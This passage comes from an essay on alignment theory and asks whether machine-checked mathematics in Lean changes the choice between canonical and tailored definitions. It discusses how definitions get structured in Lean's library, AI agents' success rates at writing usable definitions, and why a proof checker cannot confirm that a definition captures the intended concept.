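The proposal relies on a forecast that AI will be cheap, fast and "only mildly creative" for a short period. That period may already be over in mathematics. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems now produce new results faster than experts can carefully check the proofs. More capable AI might make tailored definitions easier to produce, but it would weaken Sahil's assumption that the important insights will come from people.

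A more serious difficulty is that results may not carry over from one formalism to another, a problem that ARIA's plan for many modelling languages also faces. If every project has its own definition of deception, someone has to prove how the definitions relate before a safety result from one project can support another. Canonical definitions make those proofs unnecessary. Live theory would need AI systems that can produce them reliably, and recent work on machine-checked mathematics gives some idea of how far off that is.

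### Does machine-checked mathematics change the choice?

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians are used to moving between several definitions of the real numbers, but in Lean they have to pick one and stick with it, as *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library* (Baanen, 2025) observes. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) says that structuring definitions is the hardest part of writing mathematics this way. Contributors to Lean's library often choose a definition by trial and error, proving standard theorems about each candidate and dropping candidates that are hard to work with.

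One of their examples is the matroid, which generalises the idea of independent directions. If three arrows lie on a flat page and no two are along the same line, any two are independent but all three together are not. One can define this matroid by its independent sets (the empty set, the single arrows and the pairs) or by its bases, which are the largest independent sets (the three pairs). Either list determines the other. The library's definition includes both, plus a clause linking them. The redundancy makes the definition less elegant on paper, but it lets proofs use whichever notion is handier.

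Other choices are made purely to suit the software. The library defines the inverse of 0 as 0 so that users can write the inverse of any number without first proving that it isn't 0. Nobody takes this as a discovery about division, but it shows that a definition can be best for a library because of how the software works.

AI systems are still unreliable at writing definitions that others can build on. Pan and colleagues had AI agents write Lean definitions for eight mathematical theories, then had another agent use those definitions to state later results, from basic properties to research-level theorems. When the agents worked from textbook passages, only 25 to 50 per cent of their sets of definitions could support all the later statements without workarounds. Rewriting the informal definitions more clearly raised the rate to as much as 77.5 per cent, averaged over the models. This fits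 Carnap's advice to clarify a vague concept before replacing it, and suggests that part of the difficulty arises before the formal work begins.

The same tools make mistakes easier to fix. *EconCSLib (2026)*, which describes a Lean library for computational economics, reports that AI is useful for adapting proofs after someone revises a definition. That should make it less necessary to keep an inferior definition just because many theorems depend on it. A proof checker can also prevent someone from claiming an equivalence in cases where it fails. If Garrabrant had written his eight definitions of observability in Lean, he couldn't have completed the proof that they are equivalent without dealing with the agent that has no options.

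A proof checker can't determine whether a definition captures the intended concept. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) makes this point about theorems. The computer certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to review whether the statement means what they intended. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes dividing the work of overseeing AI in the same way, with a person checking the question and the verifier checking the answer.

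Pan and colleagues could test definitions because they already knew which later theorems the definitions had to support. Alignment theorists are still working out which theorems their own definitions should support. They can use Lean to find out sooner whether a definition leads to short proofs, but no proof checker could have resolved Gödel's doubt about Church's proposal.
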